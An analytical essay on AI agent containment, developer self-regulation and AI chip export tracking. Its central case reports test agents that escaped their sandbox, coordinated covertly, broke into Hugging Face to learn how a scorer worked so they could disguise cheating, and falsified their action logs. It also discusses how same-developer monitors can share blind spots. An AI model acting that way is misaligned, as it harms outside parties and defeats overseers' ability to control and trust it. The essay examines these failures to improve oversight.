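Huang sees escaped agents as an engineering problem, comparable to making cars safer. He doesn't reject all regulation but has called the recent demands for it a distraction and the labs' apocalyptic warnings odd. In this view, nobody should rely on a model to police itself, because an agent that runs into a bug or a missing tool will look for another way to finish its task. Agents therefore need a boundary they cannot influence.

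Huang has plenty of support on the technical point. Ashley (2026), in *OpenShell Redraws the Agent Control Plane*, credits the runtime with making controls "structurally enforced rather than behaviorally requested", but also asks in the title whether OpenShell is an open standard or a product launch. IMDA and Microsoft's Nadim Abdo also agree with Huang on this point. In each of the recent incidents that Nvidia cites, an agent got around application-level controls, so a limit beneath that level is the obvious thing to add.

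Huang's own comparison gives little support to the idea that engineering can replace rules. Volvo introduced the three-point seat belt in 1959 and let other carmakers use the patent, much as Nvidia has given away OpenShell. American law then required belts in new cars from 1968, because many buyers and manufacturers had not bothered with them.

Nvidia's technical post makes a better comparison, to web browsers. Browsers became safe when they stopped trusting the code in web pages and isolated each page from the rest of the computer, which no law forced them to do. But people can change browsers in a minute without buying a new computer, and independent researchers have spent decades attacking browsers and publishing what they found. OpenShell could plausibly gain both advantages, though replacing Sentry with another supplier's product means replacing the servers.

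This kind of boundary also protects only against an agent that departs from its operator's wishes. Tom's Hardware objects that the platform does nothing about people who use powerful tools to do harm. A criminal who runs an agent under OpenShell writes the policy that OpenShell enforces, and the people the agent attacks have no say in it. Some of the rules that Huang calls a distraction address this problem, and no improvement in the runtime would make them unnecessary.

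The labs that want regulation also have a stake in the outcome. Tom's Hardware reports that sceptics see their warnings partly as marketing and partly as an attempt to shape the rules, and that a plaintiff has sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI under antitrust law, accusing them of agreeing to slow down. Because everyone in the industry has a stake, self-interest alone is not enough to dismiss an argument.

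Huang's case would be stronger with evidence that the labs put their riskiest work inside such boundaries without a law requiring it. At the launch, Boitano would not say whether OpenAI or Anthropic planned to use the platform to monitor training runs, and referred reporters to the companies. By October, Nvidia said it was working with model developers on OpenShell for advanced model research, but did not say which developers had moved which experiments into it. A lab that runs experiments in OpenShell still writes its own policy, and OpenShell does not require that policy to be strict.

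## OpenAI, the Hugging Face break-in and rules that developers write for themselves

A developer that writes the policy for its own experiments also decides what to do when one goes wrong. In July 2026, agents in an internal OpenAI test escaped their test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI was responsible for all five jobs at the time, from building the barriers around the agents to halting the run.

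OpenAI's interest here was in speed rather than in pleasing customers, because the test was internal and the main model involved was never meant for release. When OpenAI (2026) first described the incident publicly, it acknowledged that the stricter controls it was adding would slow its research. Whoever had to decide whether to stop a test faced much the same pressure as a supplier whose guardrail reduces its sales.

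### What OpenAI knew and when

The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and use flaws in software. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. According to OpenAI's August technical report, agents in training had been getting around both limits since May, partly by leaving notes for one another on a shared internal service.

| Date (2026) | What happened | What followed, and who decided it |
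|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handle the July incident remain unaware of how much this matters |
| 27 June | A security alert leads responders to an ExploitGym run and its message board | OpenAI's on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | Responders find that agents have taken administrator control of the shared service | OpenAI rebuilds the service and resumes the tests on 7 July |
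| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detects them and shuts them out |
| 16 July | Hugging Face still does not know who is responsible | Hugging Face discloses the break-in and reports it to law enforcement |
| 19 July | An alert flags unusual activity inside OpenAI's own network | OpenAI stops the ExploitGym runs and investigates |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its agents were involved | OpenAI tells Hugging Face |
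| 21 July | | OpenAI tells the public |
| 26 August | | OpenAI publishes its technical report, on the same day as outside investigators publish theirs |

Until 11 July, every decision in the table was OpenAI's to make. Hugging Face, which would bear the damage, had no way of knowing there was anything to decide.

The advice of 27 June looks like the worst mistake, but it was also a close judgement, the kind in which a company's interests can sway its staff without their noticing. Agents in a hacking test are supposed to probe things, so an alert about probing could easily seem normal. The downside of stopping the run was obvious to everyone involved, while the harm from letting it continue fell on outsiders two weeks later. Ordinary confusion explains the advice just as well, since one team had seen the warning signs in May and another handled the alert. Only OpenAI's internal messages could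 show which explanation is right, and OpenAI says it is still reviewing how its staff responded.

On 5 July the responders treated the problem as a software flaw. They blocked the route the agents had used, withdrew the credentials and told JFrog, the software's maker. The message board disappeared only as a side effect of the rebuild. By 8 July the agents had found new routes to the internet and set up another board, because the models themselves had not changed.

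Hugging Face found the intruder without OpenAI's help. OpenAI contacted it on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. On 20 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials that its agents had collected, and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked two of them after the attack. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this as how OpenAI discovered that it was responsible. OpenAI would probably have found out eventually, because the 19 July alert came from its own monitoring, though the agents had left Hugging Face six days before that alert.

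### The safeguards that the test lacked

OpenAI uses several safeguards elsewhere that it did not apply to this test.

| Safeguard | What it does | Why the test ran without it | OpenAI's later finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers | Block dangerous cybersecurity requests | They would hide how capable the model is | They would have flagged the test's output as unsafe |
| Product instructions and software | Tell the agent to stay within bounds | Research tests use shorter, generic instructions | Agents compromised outside infrastructure over 100 times less often |
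| Auto-review | Has a second model check risky actions before they happen | OpenAI left product safeguards off to measure raw ability | It would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run examined |
| Chain-of-thought monitoring | Searches a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct | OpenAI had concentrated on coding agents and some training runs | It would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in |

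OpenAI had a sound reason to leave out the classifiers, because a test of a model's most dangerous abilities isn't useful if a filter stops the model from trying. But that reason doesn't apply to monitoring. Software that reads an agent's reasoning and alerts a human doesn't change the score, so OpenAI could have monitored the model while measuring its full ability.

OpenAI's claims that the safeguards would have worked are plausible but weaker than they sound. The claim about monitoring concerns the system OpenAI runs now, which it improved in hindsight to spot this behaviour, according to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a shorter account OpenAI published with the technical report. A monitor improved this way will usually detect the case it was tuned on.

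OpenAI also doesn't report a false alarm rate. The July ExploitGym runs launched tens of thousands of agents. At a hypothetical false alarm rate of 1%, 20,000 agents would produce 200 false alerts, and someone would have to find the real one among them. Even a clear alert helps only if someone acts on it, and OpenAI let the run continue after getting one on 27 June.

About 700 agents joined the attack, so the hundredfold reduction would leave roughly seven if each agent acted alone. But the agents shared what they found, and one agent's discovery brought in hundreds of others within hours, so seven might have been enough.

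OpenAI could settle much of this with records it already holds, by running the monitor as it stood on 1 July over every transcript from May to July and letting an outsider count the misses and false alarms. Until then, the claim resembles Nvidia's claim that its own platform could have stopped the same break-in.

### The three accounts

Hugging Face published its reconstruction of the break-in on 29 July, with contributions from OpenAI (Fortune, 2026). *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces its summary. Hugging Face found that the agents had reached no customer content except five datasets, apparently connected to hacking tests, and had not affected other public models or packages. It inferred that the agents were trying to steal the answers to the test. OpenAI had given the same explanation on 21 July.

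Outside investigators corrected the earlier account of the agents' motive. Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI reading the agents' messages and reasoning. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that the agents had worked out within hours how to generate correct answers, and that they broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could pass off their cheating as honest work. They did not need to disguise it, because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how an agent had got its answer.

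The remedy depends on the agents' motive. If they wanted the answers, a company could hide them better, but if they were trying to deceive their examiner, developers would need to change how they train and grade models. OpenAI's shorter account gives the same motive as the investigators, while its technical report, published the same day, still describes agents trying to steal solutions.

The investigators also gave the first outside measure of the scale, finding that about 1,200 agents used the message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Agents sometimes gave up their own tasks to help others, and one assigned work to hundreds of others. Hugging Face could see a swarm, but not that the agents had no prior connection and had found one another by accident.

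The agents tried to falsify the records of their own actions so that a scorer would not notice the cheating, and the two August reports are hard to reconcile on whether the agents succeeded. OpenAI wrote that none of the attempts it observed had affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found false entries in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts OpenAI had given them, in which an agent seemed to run one command while running another. All of these were small, obvious tests, and the steps that set them up stayed visible, which may explain OpenAI's statement. Wijk and colleagues could not address that statement because they did not see OpenAI's report before publication. Monitors rely on such records, so it matters a great deal whether agents can falsify them.

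Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, also notes that OpenAI did not publish the instructions it gave the agents and that its report contains far less technical evidence than Hugging Face's. According to the investigators' summary, the instructions told each agent to use one particular flaw and warned that it would fail otherwise, so the agents broke an explicit rule rather than exploiting a loophole.

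The outsiders could examine only what OpenAI agreed to, which was seven questions covering 26 June to 13 July. That scope left out OpenAI's safeguards, its handling of the incident and most of the warning signs from May and June. The public learned of the May activity only on 5 August, a week after the two sides had settled the scope. So nobody outside OpenAI has publicly examined the decision of 27 June.

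OpenAI asked one of the seven questions, whether the test itself had contributed. The investigators answered that it had. The people who wrote the test think that roughly 30 to 40% of the target programs may be impossible to exploit in the intended way, and agents given an impossible task looked for ways to cheat. The answer is correct as far as anyone can tell, but it also moves some of the blame onto a benchmark that other people wrote.

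OpenAI could also redact anything that was not already public. The investigators say that the text acknowledges any redaction important to their conclusions. They took no fee but used about $400,000 of free computing credit from OpenAI. They also admit that they did not want to discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, which influenced some of their drafting and redaction choices. They stand by their conclusions, but the admission shows how outside investigators can have a conflict of interest without being paid.

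*Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face's first report on the break-in, contains a complaint that neither August report addresses. The company says it tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, whose suppliers it did not name, but their guardrails blocked the work because they could not tell a defender from an attacker. It switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own computers. The attacking agents had run with reduced cyber safeguards, because their developer could switch those safeguards off. OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives trusted defenders easier access to its models, but a smaller victim might not be invited.

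### The case for OpenAI

OpenAI disclosed its role a day after finding the link. Platformer stresses that no rule required the company to publish this much detail or to let outsiders investigate. When the investigators complained about gaps in their first set of about 285 transcripts, OpenAI invited them back and gave them nearly 1,200 more, some of them duplicates. They rewrote much of their report as a result and called the exercise an excellent precedent.

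OpenAI also accepted setbacks to its own work. It stopped all training and use of the model that had led the attack, and paused part of the training of models it meant to release. In late August its largest planned training run was still on hold. It now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, the released model involved in the attack, uses tools in training or tests. If staff who receive the most serious kind of alert cannot show within 30 minutes that it is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Under such a rule, the on-call staff in June would have had to justify continuing the activity rather than stopping it.

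The disclosure was perhaps less voluntary than it looks. Hugging Face's investigation had already turned up the name of an OpenAI server, so silence would have been risky. The account of 21 July mentioned none of the earlier warnings, and by 24 July OpenAI was promising a full report without giving a date (Fortune, 2026). At the end of August, its two publications still differed on the early signals. OpenAI wrote in the technical report that these "could have" triggered an earlier response, and in the shorter account that they "should have".

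Outside enforcement has been much lighter than the incident might suggest. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The security expert Schneier asks why prosecutors have not charged OpenAI under the main American computer-crime law, and suspects that the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have caused an international crisis. That law depends largely on intent, which is hard to establish when no human planned the break-in. If prosecutors don't bring charges for that reason, the public has to rely mostly on OpenAI's own candour.

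Other developers have explained less, although The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of cases of agents misbehaving across all the major AI companies. Punishing the one company that explains itself fully would lead to fewer explanations. That is a good reason to give OpenAI credit, and a better reason to require such explanations from every company.

### Rules that a developer can rewrite

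OpenAI wrote the 30-minute rule and can repeal it. The leading developers have also made larger promises of this kind in documents called safety frameworks. A framework names dangerous abilities that a model might acquire and lists the protections the company will have in place before it goes further.

Anthropic published the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, explains that Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level of danger. Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026. Semafor describes the old policy as a binary trigger and the new one as a more flexible set of responses. An Anthropic executive said that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were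 "blazing ahead".

Anthropic (2026) presented the revision as a way to keep what had worked and to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. This is partly justified. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) provides for published risk reports, with rules on redactions and outside review. In terms of the five jobs, Anthropic took on more reporting and let others do some of the checking, but it loosened its promise about stopping.

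The argument about competitors is serious because it doesn't depend on developers being selfish. Suppose, with invented numbers, that pausing a model costs a developer 5 in lost sales. The pause prevents 10 of harm if no rival releases a similar model, but only 1 if a rival releases one a few weeks later. Even a company that bore all the harm itself would pause in the first case but not in the second. This is the best argument for a rule that binds every developer at once.

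The developer making this argument also decides whether its rivals are ahead, and it gains from deciding that they are. Anthropic already had competitors in 2023, when it promised to pause. A pause commitment doesn't constrain a company until a model becomes dangerous enough to trigger it, so the company is tempted to revise it just as it starts to matter. It would be fairer to specify the relevant evidence about rivals in advance and have someone else judge it. The new policy has an appendix on commitments related to competitors, but Anthropic can rewrite that too. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) replaced version 3.0 after 37 days.

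thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now regard such promises by any lab as worthless. "Broke" is arguable, because Anthropic withdrew its promise openly rather than violating it in secret. But others had relied on the promise. GovAI notes that these frameworks served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union, whose legislators had no say when Anthropic changed its policy.

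Anyone can compare the old and new versions of a rewritten rule, but it is harder to catch a company that keeps the wording and changes how it interprets it. In February the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating California's AI safety law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had treated the model as "high" risk in cybersecurity under its own framework. According to Fortune (2026), the framework requires special safeguards at that level against a model that deceives people or sabotages safety research, and the Midas Project could find no sign of them.

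OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". It pointed to a narrower reading in the safety report it had released with the model, under which the extra safeguards apply only when a model combines high cyber risk with the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI did not think this model had that ability.

OpenAI deserves some credit for caution. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* says the company was treating the model as high risk without definitive evidence that it had reached the threshold. A company trying to evade its own rule would have waited for that evidence. But OpenAI wrote the rule, judged whether the model met it and then clarified what the rule meant in a document published alongside the product that the clarification allowed. Even if OpenAI's reading is the natural one, outsiders would trust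 it more if the company had settled it before it had a model to release. California's law doesn't solve this problem, because a developer's duty to follow its own framework is only as strict as the framework.

Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that AI safety experts took the July break-in as a sign that OpenAI's models had reached the "critical" level in cybersecurity, the one above "high". (Its columnist discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic.) OpenAI answered that it would first finish its review and then, under its framework, consult a group of its own staff and a committee of its foundation's board.

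### When the monitor comes from the same developer

OpenAI's new rules rely heavily on models that monitor other models. Its auto-review has a second model approve an agent's risky actions, and its monitors read the reasoning of agents in training. Using models makes sense at this scale, because no human staff could read what tens of thousands of agents write. But if both models come from the same developer, they were probably trained on similar data with similar methods, and they may make the same mistakes.

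Accuracy figures hide this problem. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 decisions and wrongly goes ahead with a forbidden action in 200 of them, and a monitor judges 95% of the decisions correctly. If the monitor's errors fall at random, it misses 5% of the 200, so 10 forbidden actions get through. If it instead fails on half of the cases that fooled the agent, 100 get through, and its overall accuracy can still be 95%. A buyer who sees only the accuracy figure can't tell these monitors apart.

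Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed a way to measure the overlap. Two accurate models will agree often simply because both are usually right, so the measure asks how much they agree beyond that:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 90% of a set of four-option questions correctly. If their errors were unrelated, both would be right 81% of the time and would choose the same wrong option about 0.3% of the time, so they would agree on 81.3% of the questions. If they actually agree on 90%, their similarity is (0.90 − 0.813) / (1 − 0.813), or about 0.46. A score of 0 means they agree no more often than their accuracy predicts, and 1 means they always agree. The researchers' full version also uses the probability each model gives to every option, so it detects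 when two models lean toward the same wrong answer.

Using this measure, they found that models grading other models' answers gave higher marks to those that made similar mistakes, even after accounting for the models' actual ability. A stronger model trained on a weaker model's labels improved more when the two knew different things. Across many models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes. The last result is the most worrying, because the work of capable models is the hardest for humans to check themselves. It also means that buying the monitor from a different developer may help less each year.

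These experiments used mostly exam-style questions, and a model that makes the same chemistry errors as an agent may still notice that the agent is breaking into a server. The investigation of the July attack comes closer to the real task. Wijk and colleagues had too many transcripts to read, so they analysed them with GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the attacking agents. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing.

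In one case an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with a harmless-sounding description. The reviewing model failed to spell out that this was deceptive. When the investigators had a second instance of the same model look again, it was more lenient, replying that the first might have made the conduct sound too worrying, partly because the other agents had approved it. The investigators saw no sign that the model was lying to them, but they could not rule that out. A single case doesn't show how often this happens, and a model from another company might have been just as lenient.

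Hugging Face did its own analysis with another developer's model, but it could not see the agents' reasoning and got the motive wrong. The METR and Redwood team had the reasoning but had to use a model that had taken part in the break-in to read it. The best arrangement would be for a model that OpenAI did not make to read OpenAI's records. Confidentiality is a fair objection to sending those records to a competitor, but an open-weight model can run on OpenAI's own computers, as GLM-5.2 ran on Hugging Face's.

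OpenAI could use the July transcripts to test how much this matters. It could give them to several monitors, some its own and some from other developers, and count how many dangerous actions each one misses and how many they all miss. If OpenAI's monitors miss the same actions and an outside model catches them, a second OpenAI monitor adds little. OpenAI's technical report recommends overlapping, independent controls for every security objective, and the test would show whether its monitors count as independent. A fixed limit on what an agent can reach is another way to add an independent control, although in July the agents defeated several limits that OpenAI had tested.

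## Nvidia and the tracking of exported chips

Nvidia's agent guardrails help it sell chips, but reliable tracking of its exported chips would probably reduce its sales, because some of the chips reach buyers whom American law bars. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, and smugglers get around the restrictions. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites a 2025 Financial Times investigation that found $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had reached China in three months. Typically, a shell company in a country such as Malaysia imports the chips legally, relabels them, ships them on and disappears.

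*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) explains that under US law, Nvidia is responsible for a reseller's diversion of chips only if it knows about the plan, although it must look into warning signs and may not deliberately avoid them. A tracking system would reduce Nvidia's sales and, by giving it more knowledge of diversion, make it responsible for more of the harm. Nvidia therefore has two reasons to delay building one.

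### How a chip proves its identity

Inspectors can visit a data centre and compare the serial numbers on its servers with export records. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men connected with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the scheme involved non-working replica servers with the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, and one defendant posed as an assistant from the site's law firm.

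Attestation relies on a secret inside the chip, which is much harder to copy than a sticker. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) worked out how attestation operates on Nvidia's H100 chip, partly by intercepting messages between the chip and its software.

1. During manufacture, Nvidia burns a unique secret key into the chip. Nobody can change the key, and only one security processor on the chip can read it. Nvidia also signs a certificate that identifies the chip as genuine.
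2. When the chip starts, it combines the secret with measurements of its firmware (the built-in software that runs it) to produce a second key for signing reports. Altered firmware would produce a different key.
3. A verifier, which is a program on the customer's side, checks a chain of five certificates that runs from the chip up to Nvidia's root certificate. The verifier uses its own copy of the root, so a tampered driver can't supply a false one. It also asks an Nvidia server whether Nvidia has revoked any of the certificates.
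4. The chip sends a signed report containing 64 measurements of its firmware and settings, and the verifier checks the signature.
5. The verifier compares the measurements with the correct values, which it downloads from Nvidia, and rejects the chip if any differ.

A replica server would fail this check because it could not sign the report.

Anyone can check the signature, but trusting the result requires trusting Nvidia, which installs the key, signs the certificates, decides which to revoke and publishes the correct values. Someone who obtained the private key behind the root certificate could certify chips that don't exist. Nvidia advertises attestation as "independent confirmation" that a system is genuine, but the confirmation is independent of the data centre's owner, not of Nvidia. Nvidia (2026) states that it does not support anyone else's attestation certificates for a companion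 security chip.

Gu and colleagues describe most of the system as closed and had to infer much of how it works. When they scanned the H100's control registers with its protections switched on, 1,042 fields still returned values, and no public document explains what each one does. They asked Nvidia to explain why these fields need to stay visible.

For smuggling, though, Nvidia's conflict of interest probably matters most in how it requests and follows up on chips' reports, not in its use of the keys. Nvidia could ask only some customers' chips for reports, or do nothing when a chip fails to respond. Either would be far easier than using the keys to hide a diversion, which would require forging a chip's identity, a serious fraud that many employees might discover.

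### How the timing of a reply limits a chip's location

Attestation shows which chip is responding but not where it is. To check the chip's location, a landmark server in a known place sends it a random number, the chip signs and returns the number, and the server times the round trip. The random number prevents the chip's owner from preparing a response in advance.

Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal spent at most 5 milliseconds travelling each way, so a chip connected by fibre is within 1,000 km of the server. In general, a round trip of *t* milliseconds puts it within 100 × *t* km. Radio and satellite signals can come close to the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond, which no signal can beat. That raises the strict limit to 150 × *t* km, or 1,500 km for a 10-millisecond reply. Suppose a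 customer says that its chips are in Malaysia and the landmark server is in Singapore:

| Round trip | Greatest distance over fibre | Strict limit | What the server can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 ms | 300 km | 450 km | The chip is in or near Singapore |
| 10 ms | 1,000 km | 1,500 km | The chip is not in Shanghai, about 3,800 km away, or even on Hainan island, nearly 2,000 km away |
| 40 ms | 4,000 km | 6,000 km | The chip could be in Shanghai, or in Malaysia on a slow connection |

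A smuggler can delay a chip's reply to a server's question but can't make it travel faster than light. A computer in Malaysia could pass the question on to a chip in Shanghai, but only the chip can sign the answer, so the detour adds time. A quick reply is therefore strong evidence that the chip is near the server, though a slow one proves little about where it is. The time the chip takes to sign also makes it seem farther away, so over fibre a chip that needs 5 milliseconds could be up to 500 km closer than it seems.

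Several landmark servers can narrow the area. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) tested this on a rented chip, checking its true location and 11 false ones around the world. The timings were consistent with the true location and ruled out all but two of the false ones. One of the 169 probes that responded had a wrong registered location, revealed by its impossibly fast reply, so whoever runs the landmark servers must also verify where they are. Satellite positioning seems simpler, but *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) warns that attackers can fake GPS signals, though some newer satellite services resist this better.

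The largest gap in the check is that a chip can't respond while it is in a crate or warehouse, and smugglers usually divert chips in transit. They can also keep a stolen server offline once it reaches China. The check is therefore useful only if someone must explain why a chip has stopped responding. Honest owners also switch servers off for repairs or run them on closed networks. If, hypothetically, 2% of 100,000 chips stopped responding for innocent reasons each month, investigators would have 2,000 cases a month to look into. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls, is already short of money and modern technology.

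A well-equipped lab might also extract the key from a chip and use it to answer location checks from anywhere. Even a perfect location check wouldn't show who is using the chip, since Chinese companies can rent computing power in Malaysia without moving any hardware.

Avellar and Grunewald nevertheless rate the method as highly effective and not invasive. They argue that a check doesn't have to be impossible to evade, as long as it makes evasion more expensive. They would use timing as the first alarm and send inspectors when something looks wrong. This seems right, because the replica servers in the Super Micro case would have given no signed answer.

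### Nvidia's changing position

On a trip to Taiwan in 2025, Huang said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", according to Transformer. That May, Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks, and in July the White House's AI Action Plan supported exploring them. China's cyber regulator soon questioned Nvidia about the H20, a weaker chip made for the Chinese market. Schneier (2025) reported in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* that the regulator said American experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips could be tracked and shut down remotely.

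Nvidia replied in August with a statement in English and Chinese, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* noted. Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* denies that its chips contain any of these and says they never should. It mostly argues against remote off-switches, although the Chip Security Act chiefly requires location checks and reports of suspected smuggling. The bill also directs the Commerce Department to study further safeguards, so Nvidia's fear of a switch had some basis. The statement allows for "optional software features, controlled by the user".

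In December 2025 Nvidia announced software that it presented as an optional way for data centres to monitor power use and failing parts. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns*, Reuters reported that the software could also estimate a chip's location from signal delay, but Nvidia did not formally confirm this. PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs* described the estimate as about as accurate as one based on an internet address.

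The product, Fleet Intelligence, became generally available in May 2026. Nvidia did not mention smuggling in its announcement. It supported attestation only on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, not on the previous generation, Hopper, which includes the H100 and H200. Gu and colleagues had run attestation on an H100, so the hardware can do it.

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. The tool covers over 100,000 chips, fewer than the hundreds of thousands Nvidia runs in its own cloud. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* found no published enforcement procedure or penalty. A shell company that buys servers through a distributor and never claims to be a cloud provider would apparently escape the requirement.

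### The bill and the export rules

The United States has both loosened and tightened its chip export rules this year. In January the Commerce Department began reviewing some chip sales to China case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. Under President Trump's terms, the government takes a 25% fee, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration greenlights Nvidia AI chip exports to China*. The change covered the H200 but not the more powerful Blackwell and Rubin chips, Newsday reported. Nvidia has since stopped selling the H200 in China.

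On 17 November the department tightened the rules for other countries. Companies now need a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). The rules also aim to stop Chinese companies from using the chips remotely. In July Nvidia had warned that the proposal could have "a material impact on our business", according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

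The Chip Security Act is close to becoming law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it in March (Asianet Newsable, *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*), and the Senate later put it into its version of the annual defence bill. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that on 3 December the last lawmaker whose approval it needed agreed to keep it in the final bill. Congress still has to pass the bill, as it has every year for half a century. In November the Trump administration was discussing the bill's chip measures with lawmakers but had not endorsed them, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

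The bill leaves the Commerce Department to decide how manufacturers must track their chips. The rules could be as strict as requiring every chip to respond to a weekly check, or as weak as letting manufacturers rely on what customers tell them. Nvidia will no doubt want to influence them.

Nvidia's best-documented lobbying concerned a different measure, the Gain AI Act, which would have given American buyers first claim on advanced chips. Eastland reports that in 2025 Nvidia led a successful effort, backed by the White House, to remove the act from the defence bill. Senator Jim Banks, its sponsor, told Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million fighting it. Nvidia now says it has always supported first access for American and allied customers and trusts Congress to set export limits.

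### Huang's testimony

On 3 December 2026 Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia's chips into China. According to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026), he said the supply chain was too complicated to track and attributed the diversion to "our customers' customers' customer". He insisted that Nvidia had complied with export law and had never knowingly diverted chips. Hürriyet Daily News' *Nvidia chief acknowledges chip smuggling to China* reported that he added in written testimony that he believed the company had not sold restricted chips to customers it suspected of planning to divert them.

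The account of a long supply chain is plausible, since Nvidia sells to server makers and distributors, who sell to many smaller resellers. For example, Blackwell servers turned up in a Shanghai data centre this autumn, and their maker, Gigabyte, confirmed that it had originally shipped them to a Malaysian customer, according to *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers*. But a supply chain too long to track through paperwork is the best argument for checking the chips themselves.

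Much of the hearing concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company that bought Nvidia's chips. According to IBTimes UK's *You Want Us To Believe You're This Naive?*, the Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the following month. Huang said Nvidia's general counsel made that decision after some inspections of shipments were blocked. Nvidia deserves credit for acting on the obstruction, though it acted only after investigators had asked for the records. Huang said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips and was still looking into it.

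Huang also had a personal conflict of interest. He had a relationship with Alice Huang (not related to him), then a Megaspeed executive, and did not tell Nvidia's board or the government about it. American officials suspect her of links to Chinese intelligence, but prosecutors have brought no public charges against her, and he says he never believed she was a spy. Whether or not the suspicion is correct, he should not have had any say over how closely Nvidia checked Megaspeed.

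The Justice Department is investigating the possible smuggling. President Trump said on 4 December that nothing in the testimony warranted Huang's departure, Hürriyet Daily News reported. Lawmakers were less satisfied, and after the general counsel testified, Representative Brian Mast compared Nvidia's controls to those of a company that makes chips for video games, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). Nvidia did start out making video game chips, and weak controls left over from that time would be incompetence rather than bad faith.

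### The argument against an off-switch

Nvidia's objection to a remote off-switch is sound regardless of who makes it. Its processors run hospital scanners and air-traffic systems as well as AI data centres. If one secret key could shut down any chip, anyone who stole it could shut down all of them, and so could a government that ordered Nvidia to use it. Customers abroad would have to trust every future American administration not to give that order.

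A switch that worked on smuggled chips would be even riskier. A command sent over the internet can't reach a chip kept offline, so the chip would have to stop by itself unless it regularly received permission to continue. If the system that grants permission failed, honest customers' chips would stop too, perhaps during a hospital scan. Dividing the key among several organisations would make it harder to steal, but would not prevent such a failure.

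Nvidia's statement cites the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the National Security Agency introduced in 1993 with built-in access for the government. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, showed that users could keep the encryption and defeat the government's access. AT&T was selling telephones that contained the chip, so the finding hurt his own employer's product. Engineers with no product to sell have made similar arguments against built-in access ever since.

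Without a kill switch, smuggled chips keep working. A location check can only show that a chip is missing, and a buyer in Shanghai loses nothing when Nvidia finds out. Even so, a switch that could disable the world's AI hardware seems too dangerous, at least until someone designs one that an outage or a single theft can't trigger.

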